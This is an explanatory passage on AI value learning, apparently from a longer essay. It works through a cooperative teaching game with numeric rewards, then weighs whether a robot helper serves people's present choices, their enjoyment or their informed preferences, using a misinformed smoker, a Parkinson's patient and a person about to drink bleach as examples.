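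Suppose θ = 0.51, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, they would make two, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that took this as ordinary expert behaviour, and had started with all values of θ equally likely, would conclude that θ was probably well above a half and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own action earns only 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. The total reward is then about 4.1 higher, after subtracting the 0.02 lost on the person's own action.

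An observer using ordinary IRL would misread this helpful signal, because making one of each is optimal for someone acting alone only if θ is exactly 0.5. Whether an action directly reveals what a person wants therefore depends on whether they are acting for its immediate result or to teach someone.

The game solves the problem of the robot wanting coffee for itself, but it assumes that the person knows θ and θ doesn't change. The Parkinson's patient's urge to gamble varies with drug dose, and someone who is still learning may not know what they will enjoy. The game also doesn't specify whether θ should describe what people choose, what they enjoy, or what they would want if they knew more.

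### Choices, enjoyment and informed preferences

De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. He asks whether an AI should help them smoke, and leaves the question open.

Suppose smoking has a reward of +2 for this person and serious illness has a reward of −20. Smoking raises their chance of illness by 20 percentage points, but they think it makes no difference. They therefore value smoking at +2, and with β = 1 they choose it 88% of the time. If they knew the true risk, they would value it at 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2 and choose it 12% of the time.

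A robot that serves people's present choices will bring the cigarettes. There is a good case for this, since people usually know more about their own lives than a robot does, and a robot that overrules them may be relying on mistaken guesses about their beliefs. Many people also value making their own decisions, even when those decisions turn out badly. But such a robot would also help the Parkinson's patient gamble, although the patient may find the urge disturbing and get no more pleasure from gambling than before.

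A robot that served people's enjoyment would avoid that result. This aim also fits the reasonable thought that there is little point in helping someone get something that will never make anyone feel better. The robot could still help with unpleasant means such as Miriam's injection, as long as it took into account the illness she avoids. However, people care about things other than how they feel, such as keeping a promise to someone who has died. Enjoyment is also hard to measure. People's memories of an episode can depend very little on how long it lasted, and Berridge cites evidence that paying attention to a pleasure can reduce it.

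Informed preferences give the most plausible answer for the smoker with the false belief. To work them out, the robot has to keep the person's rewards fixed and recalculate the value of smoking using the correct risk. Separating reward from value makes this possible, since a robot that had recorded only "smoking: +2" could not redo the calculation.

Nobody can observe what a person would choose with better information until the person has it. The robot may be wrong about the facts or about how the person would respond to them, and "you would agree with me if you knew more" is an easy excuse for ignoring someone. Even an informed choice may differ from what the person would prefer on reflection, since an addict's "wanting" can persist after they recognise the harm.

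Often the robot can avoid guessing by telling the smoker about the risk. If they stop, they were smoking because of a false belief about the risk. If they understand the risk and still think smoking is worth it, the case for respecting their choice is much stronger. If they keep smoking but ask for help to quit, the request is probably better evidence of what they want than their smoking is.

A robot doesn't always have time to ask what a person wants. If someone is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, the robot should stop them first and explain afterwards. It can be confident that they wouldn't drink it if they knew what it was, because almost no one would, whereas informed preferences about smoking vary more.
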